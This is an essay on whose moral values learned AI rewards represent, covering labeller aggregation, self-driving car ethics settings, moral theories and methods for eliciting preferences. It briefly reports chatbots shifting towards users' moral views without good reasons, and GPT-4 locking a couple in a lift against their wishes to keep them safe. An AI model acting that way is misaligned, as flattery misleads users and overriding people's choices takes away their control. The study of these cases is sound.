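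They then compared words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", with words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative prompts, which asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency. For Llama-based models, they included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

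These reward models came from various developers, so differences in their preference data could have contributed to the gap. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preferences and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Training on roughly 100,000 preferences from another dataset largely removed it, but reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both. The gap was also large in a pair of models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, though their method deliberately preserves part of the original model.

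The same leanings were present before any reward modelling. Reversing the $e^{\beta r}$ formula for an ideal optimiser gives the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P_{\text{Llama}}(y)}{P_{\text{Gemma}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

If β is 1 and Llama is ten times as likely as Gemma to answer "Freedom", the first term is 2.3. Very rare tokens can produce huge ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each difference by the token's average probability in the two models. On this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

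Most of this evidence concerns single words. Earlier work found similar patterns in answers a few tokens long, but these results don't show how a reward model would score longer answers, such as advice about leaving elderly parents to take a job abroad. However, the controlled experiment establishes that identical labels can produce rewards with different leanings. A developer who chooses Llama over Gemma for its speed or licence may also be choosing between values, in a way labellers can't see.

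### Can the developer call these the users' values?

Somebody has to make these decisions. If Reddy and colleagues had set the constants at 1 and −1, they would still have decided that one good step offsets one unsafe step. Leaving out the instructions wouldn't make the labels purer either, because labellers would have to guess what the question meant.

Some evidence suggests that discussing comparisons and pooling labels reduce error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers who compared summaries agreed with one another between 65 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on difficulty, and about 95 per cent of the time after discussing the comparisons. Taking the most common label from three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. However, agreement also rises when one person persuades the others or everyone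 adopts the same rule. If a developer writes the rule and then measures labellers' agreement with its own researchers, high agreement may mean only that labellers applied the developer's standard consistently.

Critics can fairly object when a developer presents the result as simply what users want. Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT reflected the contractors who labelled its outputs, the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts, and they did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. However, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, who found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. Some developers publish the values they want their models to have, but readers can't tell from those values how the developer screened labellers or broke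 ties.

A more representative panel of labellers would answer only part of the objection. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, replacing women's ratings with men's changed toxicity by 0.035, while replacing the full set of ratings with a majority vote changed it by 0.084. Some of the second difference may come from the amount of data. Even so, the way a developer combines labels could alter the model more than its choice of labellers does.

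The claim to represent users is strongest where other reasonable settings would lead to the same behaviour, which a developer can check by retraining with different settings. In ReQueST, both sets of constants favour a step that is certainly good over a neutral one, and a neutral step over one that is certainly unsafe, so the user's labels settle those cases. But if a step is either good or unsafe, and the probability that it is unsafe is between 9 and 91 per cent, the developer's choice of constants settles the matter, because the map constants reject the step in favour of a neutral one and the racing constants accept it.

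## Whose moral values should the reward represent?

No single group has a good claim to decide all the values a reward represents. Users have the best claim over choices that mainly affect themselves. That claim weakens when other people bear the risk, and neither a user nor a majority should be free to impose serious harm on people who had no say. The developer has to set these limits and take responsibility for them, but this doesn't make its moral opinions better than anyone else's.

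Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem into three questions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the results into one guide for the system (aggregation). Baum argues that a developer must answer all three before the system learns anything. The system could poll people on whose values should count, but someone would first have to decide whom to poll. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

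### Who counts when a car learns to drive?

Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from the people inside it. Driving faster saves them time, but it can use more energy and pollute everyone's air. In one study he cites, energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the car. If the car learns only from its occupants, nobody else has standing, meaning that other people's values don't affect how it drives.

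Even when the reward represents only one person, it can depend on how her values are measured. Suppose an environmentalist drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. A car trained to copy her driving will go fast, while one trained on her answers to a questionnaire will drive slowly to save energy. Either method could be defended as finding her real values.

Baum gives a more extreme case. Across 41 studies, estimates of the rate at which people discount future gains and losses ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent a year, a harm fifty years away counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today, while at an infinite rate the future harm counts for nothing. Some of the spread arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rate.

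The choice of aggregation rule has moral consequences beyond those of the voting rules discussed earlier. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from everyone who talked to it on Twitter, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and a vocal minority soon taught it obscenities. Some people also hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. One person may think that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. A reward made of finite numbers has to treat both convictions as tradeable, so it misdescribes both people.

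### The case for the user

Advice about a career, diet or funeral affects the person who asks for it, and that person knows things about their own life that a hired labeller doesn't. If the user's values govern such advice, people of different religions and politics don't have to agree on one reward. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) cites Millar's argument that when machines make moral choices on someone's behalf, designers should also make a reasonable effort to leave those choices to the user.

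One difficulty is that the user may not be the only person affected, but another arises even in a private conversation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a system that adapts to each user's opinions can look pluralistic across the population while each user only hears their own view repeated. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested moral questions, both models tended to move towards the user's view without giving good reasons. The samples were small (198 and 100), and they acknowledge that any score for "principled" revision depends on someone's idea of a good reason.

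However, an assistant can serve a person's values without agreeing with everything they say. It can plan meals for a vegetarian and still tell them that their favourite supplement doesn't work. The finding is therefore a reason not to measure a user's values by their approval, but a much weaker reason to deny them authority over their own affairs. Harm to other people is a more serious problem for the user's claim, because limits on that harm have to come from somewhere other than the user.

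### The case for the developer

The developer builds the system, profits from it, and is the party an injured person can most easily find and sue. If it chooses the values itself and writes them down, the public at least knows whom to blame. Baum rejects the alternative of developers leaving the ethics to society, because they would still have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them.

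The law may also treat a developer's choice differently from a user's. In an emergency, a driver who stays on course to save their own life may be able to plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die. Contissa and colleagues doubt that a programmer could use this defence after choosing the same outcome in advance, when their own life was not in danger. They would also hold a manufacturer liable for offering passengers a setting that produced illegal behaviour.

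But being answerable for a decision does not give someone the right to impose their values through it. Yudkowsky, whose theory of machine ethics is discussed below, wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". A company with a popular chatbot could spread its view of abortion much more widely than any ordinary citizen could. Baum adds that people who work in AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds, so their opinions are unlikely to be a fair sample.

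A defender of the developer's role can accept all this and still give the developer a more limited job. The developer can decide how to consult people, publish that decision with its reasons, and change it when critics find a fault, without training the system to share the morals of the developer's employees. Baum accepts that developers impose their own views less when a system learns from society, though this can't eliminate the problem.

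### The case for people who bear the consequences

Pedestrians and neighbours rarely label the behaviour of a car or chatbot that affects them. The common idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them supports including these groups, but it also supports including more people than most developers would expect, such as children and future generations. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and they will live with the pollution from cars that learned to drive fast. Baum also discusses robots that manage livestock. If they learned only from farm managers, they might treat the animals worse than a farmhand with some sympathy for them would.

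Many beings that might have moral standing can't give labels. A cow can't answer a questionnaire, and nobody can observe the choices of people who will be born in the next century. Someone would have to answer for them, and choosing that person again raises the question of whose values count. Giving every being an equal vote could also produce absurd results. If sophisticated AI systems had standing, people could copy one until the copies outvoted humanity.

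A developer can protect people's interests without counting them as voters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) does this by adding a minimum level of welfare for each person to the system's objective. If $w_n$ is the welfare of person n and $b_n$ is their minimum, the system solves

$$\text{maximise } \sum_n w_n \quad \text{subject to } w_n \ge b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

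Suppose fast driving gives nine passengers a gain of 2 each and one roadside resident a loss of 8. Without a limit on each person's loss, the cars should always drive fast, for a net gain of 10. If nobody may lose more than 2, they can drive fast on only a quarter of trips, and the net gain falls to 2.5. This limit protects the resident even though the passengers outnumber them nine to one, but someone still has to measure the resident's loss and decide where to set the limit.

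### The case for the public

When a system affects everyone, consulting the public seems fairer than consulting only its buyers or its manufacturer. People may also accept a rule they dislike if they had an equal say in it. Another common argument is that crowds judge better than individuals, but Baum finds a tension between this argument and the one from fairness. Claiming that a crowd gives better answers requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd, and the argument from fairness was meant to avoid imposing such a standard.

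A developer also has to say which public it means. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets, even if both come from the same survey. Estimates for smaller groups are less certain because they have fewer respondents.

Majorities can also be wrong, or at least endorse things that many developers would refuse to build into a product. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, give the example of violence against children, citing UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and that about 30 per cent of adults think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. In some countries most adults think so, and a reward that followed the local majority there would favour physical punishment.

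A reward that follows public opinion also gives anyone who wants to influence it a new reason to manipulate opinion. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could even try to change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or, at worst, genocide.

Democracies reduce these dangers by combining votes with individual rights and letting later majorities reverse earlier decisions. A developer could likewise treat public opinion as an authority with limits. This would still improve on much current practice. As Kazeev and Phan say, a reward "aligned to aggregate preference" really reflects the preferences of whichever people the labelling budget happened to cover.

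### The case for reflection

A system could follow what people would value if they were better informed and had thought more carefully, rather than what they value now. Yudkowsky's 2004 version, coherent extrapolated volition, targets what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together".

An example from Sotala shows why someone might want this. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change did little harm to landowners and made air travel possible. A learner given only people's preference for unlimited ownership, without their reasons for it, could not have inferred this.

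But reflection can lead people to conclusions that others find appalling. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks that Benatar's earlier, common-sense view was probably better. He has to rely on his own moral view to say this, and Benatar would presumably reply that reflection had corrected his error. The result may also depend on when people stop reflecting and on whether they reflect alone or in groups, which can fall into groupthink. Nobody can check a prediction of humanity's ideal values against the actual ideal values.

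A more modest method avoids most of this speculation. The developer can correct a labeller's factual mistakes, show them where their answers conflict, and ask again, as Keswani and colleagues suggested for some participants in the kidney study. The labeller can then reject a conclusion they don't recognise as their own. This works only for people the developer can ask, so the developer can't use it to learn what future generations would want.

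### The passenger and the pedestrians

Even one person's answers can support different sides of this argument. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked Americans what a self-driving car should do when someone is bound to die. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people said killing the car's one passenger was more moral than killing ten pedestrians. When a different group considered saving only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23 per cent.

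People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy a car. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them both, and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for participants' own cars.

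The question a developer asks labellers affects whose interests the labels favour. If 76 per cent of labels say that sacrificing the passenger is more moral, the Bradley–Terry reward for sacrificing the passenger is about 1.2 higher than the reward for killing the pedestrians. Labels recording which car people would buy could reverse that order. Someone can sincerely give both answers, because one is about what everybody should do and the other is about what they want for themselves.

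Contissa and colleagues propose leaving the decision to the passenger, who would turn an "ethical knob" before the journey. An altruistic setting favours other people, an egoistic setting favours the passenger, and an impartial setting counts everyone equally. In a more detailed version, the passenger gives their own life a weight x between 0 and 1, and a pedestrian's life gets 1 − x. Let p be the probability that swerving kills the passenger, and q the probability that staying on course kills the pedestrian. The car swerves if

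$$x\,p < (1-x)\,q$$

With x at 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. If swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian, the weighted risks are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70 per cent, the weighted risk of staying on course falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

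An extreme setting could be very dangerous to others. A passenger who valued their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2 per cent risk of their own death. Contissa and colleagues therefore expect lawmakers or courts to set a limit. If passengers could value their own lives at most twice as much as a stranger's, the car could put the passenger first only when the passenger's risk of death was more than half the pedestrian's. The public would then set the range within which the user chooses.

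### Should everyone have the same setting?

According to Contissa and colleagues, Gogoll and Müller reject personal settings and argue that a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm in traffic would serve society's considered interest. Personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

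Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size, and all their members both ride in cars and walk. If a group's cars are impartial, 10 of its own members die each year as passengers. If its cars are self-protective, these 10 survive, but the cars kill 30 pedestrians, all from the other group. The table shows the deaths in each group.

| | B's cars are impartial | B's cars are self-protective |
|---|---|---|
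| **A's cars are impartial** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 40, B: 0 |
| **A's cars are self-protective** | A: 0, B: 40 | A: 30, B: 30 |

A has ten fewer deaths if its own cars are self-protective, whatever B chooses. B has the same incentive, so both groups choose self-protection and each loses 30 members instead of 10. A mandatory impartial setting would save 40 lives a year, and both groups would have a selfish reason to vote for it.

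This argument depends on people taking turns as passengers and pedestrians. If A's members always rode and B's members always walked, self-protective cars would save 10 people in A and kill 30 in B. The impartial rule would still save 20 lives, but A would gain nothing from accepting it. Mutual advantage doesn't protect people who can't offer anything in return, so they have to rely on their moral claim as third parties.

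A mandatory setting might also keep safer cars off the road. In Bonnefon and colleagues' sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without regulation, and 21 if the government required cars to sacrifice passengers to minimise casualties. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in groups A and B together. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, the delay would lead to as many deaths as the rule would prevent in 25 years. However, the survey asked about a product people had never used, and Bonnefon and colleagues say attitudes may change.

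The knob was partly meant to overcome this reluctance by letting buyers keep some control. But the prisoner's dilemma would remain unless selfish settings became less attractive. Contissa and colleagues suggest that passengers who choose selfish settings should pay more for insurance, because they create more risk for others. A high enough premium could persuade many to choose the impartial setting, although a rich passenger could still buy priority over a pedestrian.

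*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. But a car without an ethics setting still brakes, swerves or stays on course, and its designers' choice of default affects who is hurt. Legislators have also been cautious. Germany passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) credits Germany with taking the worldwide lead, but describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

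### Can counting labels settle a moral question?

Bonnefon and his colleagues continued their research with the Moral Machine, a website run from MIT. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) describes it as a survey in which any English-speaking visitor could judge many self-driving car scenarios and compare their answers with other people's. The site was also meant to encourage public discussion of machine ethics. Visitors chose to take part, so they were not a random sample of road users.

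A developer could use answers like these to build a voting system that fits a separate model to each person's answers, much as the kidney researchers did, and has the models vote whenever a car meets a case that nobody has labelled. The system would have all the problems of aggregation and of imagined cases that earlier sections described. Even if it had none of these problems and correctly predicted what a perfect sample of the public would choose in every case, it would still show only what people prefer.

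The philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Similarly, the fact that 76 per cent of people think a car should sacrifice its passenger doesn't by itself show that the car should do so. That conclusion requires another premise, such as that cars ought to follow the majority's moral judgement. More labels about cars can't establish this premise, and a vote on it would be circular, because accepting the result would already assume that the majority's moral judgement ought to be followed.

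A vote can make a decision legitimate without making it correct. If a city votes on whether to close its streets to cars, residents may have good reason to respect the result even if they think it was a mistake. Kazeev and Phan draw the same distinction between the legitimacy of a process for making norms and the quality of those norms. A developer can therefore use label counts to decide what a system will do, if people have reason to accept the procedure, but it shouldn't present the winning answer as morally correct just because it won.

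What a developer can learn from a label also depends on what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a label is evidence about a moral fact, and when labellers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Taking a majority vote can then help under the right conditions. According to a theorem Condorcet published in 1785, if 101 labellers each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Nobody can check which of these chances applies without already knowing the moral answer.

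Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, such as that of a culture. They would read a label as a report of what the labeller's standard requires, so two people from different cultures can give opposite labels without either being mistaken. Pooling their labels may produce a standard that belongs to neither culture. But relativism doesn't imply that the reward should follow the majority, or that developers must tolerate every local standard. Those are moral claims too, so a relativist would have to ask whose standard supports them.

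Contractualists think that right actions follow principles that people could justify to one another. To them, a label alone is weak evidence because it leaves out the reasons. If most labellers approve of beating children, a contractualist will ask whether the children could reasonably reject a rule that allows it. According to Kazeev and Phan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) take a contractualist approach to AI and would replace preference matching with standards that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate. These standards could differ by role. For example, patients and paramedics might agree on rules for dispatching ambulances that would make no sense for a personal assistant.

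Negotiation might not produce a single answer either, because different arguments about what people could agree to under fair conditions can lead to opposite actions. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that can stay on course, with a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. Leben's algorithm, inspired by Rawls, minimises the risk to whoever is worst off, so the car swerves. But someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be has a 22.5 per cent chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 45 per cent chance if it swerves. Contissa and colleagues think this person would rationally want the car to stay on course.

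Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* distinguishes moral aggregation from social aggregation. Suppose a developer gives consequentialism a weight of 60 per cent and deontology 40 per cent. If the weights express the developer's confidence in each theory, a good philosophical argument should change them. If they are the shares of the public that hold each view, the argument should change them only if it persuades people. A reward model could use the same numbers in either case, and its users would not know which they represented.

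### A floor that preferences can't breach

Kazeev and Phan want some limits to hold no matter how many people object. They propose that a system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. Other writers they cite, including Gabriel, base such limits on human rights or public deliberation.

If the reward only penalises lying, a lie's benefits can outweigh the penalty. Suppose an exaggerated claim about a treatment makes a patient more likely to take it. If the reward gives 5 for the better health outcome and subtracts 3 for the lie, lying scores 2 more than honesty. If honesty is a constraint instead, the system can't consider the lie at all, however much good it would do. Kazeev and Phan apply this constraint even to reflective values, so a system that concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of a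 kind lie still could not tell one.

They leave plenty of room for differences above the floor. A system should adapt to local languages, laws and customs, and to disagreements such as whether growth matters more than conservation. But it shouldn't help with bribery, even where bribery is normal. In Iraq and Lebanon, for instance, fewer than half of survey respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable.

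Critics could object that the floor is itself a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their choice belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be tested against something other than public opinion. They test accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules are applied predictably. This is a good reply for factual accuracy, because a claim about vaccines doesn't become true when more people believe it. It is weaker for competence, since someone has to decide which results count. They leave that to the user's goals, or to legitimate disagreement when the goals are in dispute. They also make a practical compromise on honesty. Their system would write a persuasive sales pitch, but would not invent a customer's testimonial.

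The floor gives little direct protection to third parties. Physical punishment at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A system there could accurately describe how physical punishment harms children and still help a parent use it, without lying or breaking the law. Kazeev and Phan believe that their commitments would stop a system from endorsing domestic violence, but accuracy, honesty and lawfulness don't clearly do this without a further judgement about whose welfare counts. A minimum level of welfare for each person would protect the child more directly.

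The floor also doesn't settle the trolley problem, because diverting the train and leaving it on course are both compatible with accuracy and honesty. A chatbot can present a range of reasonable views, which Wu and Bodhwani call Overton pluralism. But a self-driving car has to do one thing, and the people in front of it can't opt out of the setting its owner chose. They therefore have a much stronger claim to a public rule about such cases than anyone has to one about what a chatbot should say to an adult planning their own funeral.

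## What can be added to labels, and how much does it help?

Asking labellers better questions and adding other kinds of evidence can reduce errors in a learned reward and show where people disagree. The measured gains are modest and come mostly from simulations and small studies. None of these additions establishes which of two conflicting moral values is right. Some settle such conflicts, but only because someone has already built an answer into a principle, a formula or a default action.

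### Asking the same question twice

Repeating some questions is the cheapest addition. Suppose a labeller has a settled answer to a question but records the opposite with probability e. If the slips are independent, the chance that two answers to the same question conflict is

$$2e(1-e)$$

If people give conflicting answers to 32 per cent of repeated pairs, the error rate e is 20 per cent. A noise-corrected loss requires this number, and without repeats the developer has to guess it. The estimate will be too high if people waver between closely matched options, so the developer should also repeat questions with clear answers. The developer has to ask the person which of two conflicting answers they stand by.

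### Asking for reasons

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system that asks people to explain and reconsider their judgements. The user names a value, such as respect. The system clusters recorded behaviour and shows a typical clip from each cluster, and the user explains in a few sentences whether the behaviour is respectful. A language model then guesses which features the user relies on and suggests others. For example, it might guess that the user cares whether an agent stays in its own orchard, and ask whether picking up garbage matters too. The user can accept or reject these ideas and revise the earlier explanations.

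Next, the system asks about the clip that is hardest for it to classify, where it gives "respectful" and "disrespectful" nearly equal probabilities. The language model then serves as the reward model. It reads the whole conversation and gives each new clip a reward of 1 or 0.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent was respectful as it gathered apples among its neighbours' orchards. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas from the Moral Machine. After the dialogue, everyone labelled the same 50 cases. Blair and colleagues used 30 of these to train ordinary neural networks and 20 to test all the methods. The baseline was a language model that saw people's explanations but not the reflective dialogue.

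| Method | Examples per person | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on respectful clips and the accuracy on disrespectful clips, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Dialogue beat explanations alone by 9 percentage points in the first study and by 12 in the second, where the evidence was weaker (p = 0.05). The dialogue-based reward still misjudged about a third of cases.

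In the car study, plain labels did better than the dialogue and took less time. At the participants' average speed, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, while the dialogue took more than 18. For respect, the dialogue gave the better reward but took 16 minutes, while 30 labels would take about eight. People labelled after the dialogue, so the labels may also have benefited from the reflection it prompted.

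People's definitions of respect differed widely. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in the conversations. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three considered seven features each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. On average, two people shared 36 per cent of the features that either used. Agreement on the labels was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

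Random error alone would not explain these differences well. The network trained on pooled labels did no better than guessing, although it had 21 times as many labels as one trained on a single person. If everyone had the same standard and made occasional slips, it should have done better than the single-person network. In the car study, where eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise casualties and eight considered traffic rules, kappa was 0.46 and pooling did little harm. For networks that worked from images of the dilemmas, pooling raised accuracy from 67 to 77 per cent.

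It is less clear how much of the dialogue's advantage came from reflection. In an earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the baseline left out everything people said after the first clips, including their explanation of the hardest one. The dialogue may therefore have helped partly by supplying another example. The two versions also name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, but report the same results for the first study.

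The dialogue also changed people's views, with several participants revising their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Because the test labels came afterwards, a reward model could score well by predicting views the system had helped to form. Blair and colleagues see these changes as a benefit of reflection, and they may be, since people often overlook things they care about. But the studies did not compare different sets of suggestions or ask the same questions again later, so they can't show whether the new views were more considered or just more recent.

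Other systems give the language model even more control over the conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) instructs a model to write the question that would reveal most about the person's wishes, and includes moral reasoning among its tasks. A developer who uses such a system lets the model help choose the cases and make some considerations more prominent than others.

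### Demonstrations, corrections and descriptions

A person can also show a robot what to do, correct its attempt, or describe which features are good. These kinds of evidence help most when each makes up for a weakness in another. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) uses demonstrations to narrow the range of plausible rewards, then comparisons to choose among those that remain. Users rated a robot trained this way as more successful than one trained on demonstrations alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a 15-participant test of the same method, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons, against learning from five demonstrations.

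The method assumes that the robot's features include everything that matters to the task. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) dropped this assumption and simulated 500 people, who each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. Its learner did better than Palan's method when a feature was missing, but had no clear advantage when none was missing.

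More kinds of feedback don't always produce a better reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions of groups of similar actions. As they added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became much less accurate, while those from descriptions lost less accuracy. They then averaged the six rewards. In one simulated running task, the average matched the best single kind of feedback, but in a walking task it did no better than a typical one, and sometimes worse.

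All six kinds came from one known reward, so the simulated person's words and actions never conflicted. Real sources can also leave the same question open. For example, a demonstration on an empty track reveals as little about the trolley dilemma as a label does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources narrows the range of possible rewards if each rules out something the other leaves open. But it finds that most sources from the same environment leave similar questions open, and suggests collecting evidence in several environments instead.

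### When a person's words and actions conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what a learner should do when two sources point to different rewards. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have asked for toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one of the learner's assumptions about her is wrong, and the learner doesn't know which.

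In the second example, an assistant has to book Alice a flight. She has said she wants the shortest one, and the assistant turns this into a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which gives a reward of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table shows the rewards for the four flights on offer.

| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her bookings | Average |
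|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

An assistant that averages the two rewards books the five-hour flight, which isn't the best choice under either reward. An assistant that keeps both rewards as possibilities makes the same booking if it has to book immediately and considers them equally likely, because each flight's expected reward is then the average in the last column.

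Keeping both rewards open helps when the assistant can ask Alice which one is right. If she tells it, it can book a flight worth −18 to her in either case, instead of one with an expected reward of −35. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers her reward by less than 17. An assistant that has already replaced the two rewards with their average has no reason to ask, because it treats the −35 as certain.

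The average also depends on the scale of each reward. Doubling every number in the reward from Alice's words wouldn't change which flight that reward favours, but it would give the $6 flight the highest average. Her words and bookings don't determine the right scale, so the developer would have to choose how much each source counts.

Multiplying the evidence can be worse than averaging it. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of Alice's words and of her bookings under each possible reward, but this works only if the learner has a sound model of both. Suppose her words have a probability of 0.9 if she values speed, 0.001 if she values price and 0.05 if she cares mainly about comfort. For her bookings, the figures are 0.001, 0.9 and 0.05. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, comfort ends up with a probability of 58 per cent, even though her words favoured speed and her bookings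 favoured price.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also want the learner to consider trade-offs between the two rewards. Alice's words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her, but her bookings imply 11 cents. The $6 flight is best if an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3, so an assistant that considered only the two original rewards would never ask her about it.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates an agent that pursues the first reward in some episodes and the second in the rest, then infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different mixtures produces a range of rewards. They prove that an agent following any reward in this range does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would by following the worse of the two sources. The agent can still do badly if both sources are badly wrong.

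### Labels from written principles

Another approach replaces many of the human labels with labels from a language model that applies written principles. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first phase, a model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. The developer then trains a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, a language model labels which one better follows a randomly chosen principle, and these labels guide reinforcement learning.

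A language model doesn't get tired, and anyone can read a published list of principles, whereas finding the values implicit in 100,000 comparisons takes a good deal of analysis. But selecting principles at random is also an aggregation rule. Suppose four principles bear on a pair of answers, with three favouring the first answer and one favouring the second. If one of the four is drawn at random for each label and the model always follows it, the first answer gets 75 per cent of the labels and a lead in reward of about 1.1. A developer who writes the same concern in three different ways therefore gives it three times the weight.

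The wording also leaves room for interpretation. He and colleagues point out that a model told to minimise harm may count only physical harm in one case and include emotional harm in the next. In a test, they asked GPT-4 to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting humans come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Later it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

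He and colleagues propose two remedies from the law. The first is to rewrite ambiguous rules until interpreters agree more about what they require, as a government agency does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The second is to tell the model how to interpret a rule, as legal canons guide judges. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and report that each significantly improved agreement across a panel of interpreters. They measured disagreement by entropy. For a yes-or-no judgement, entropy is 1 bit when the panel splits evenly, about 0.47 bits when it splits nine to one, and zero when it is unanimous.

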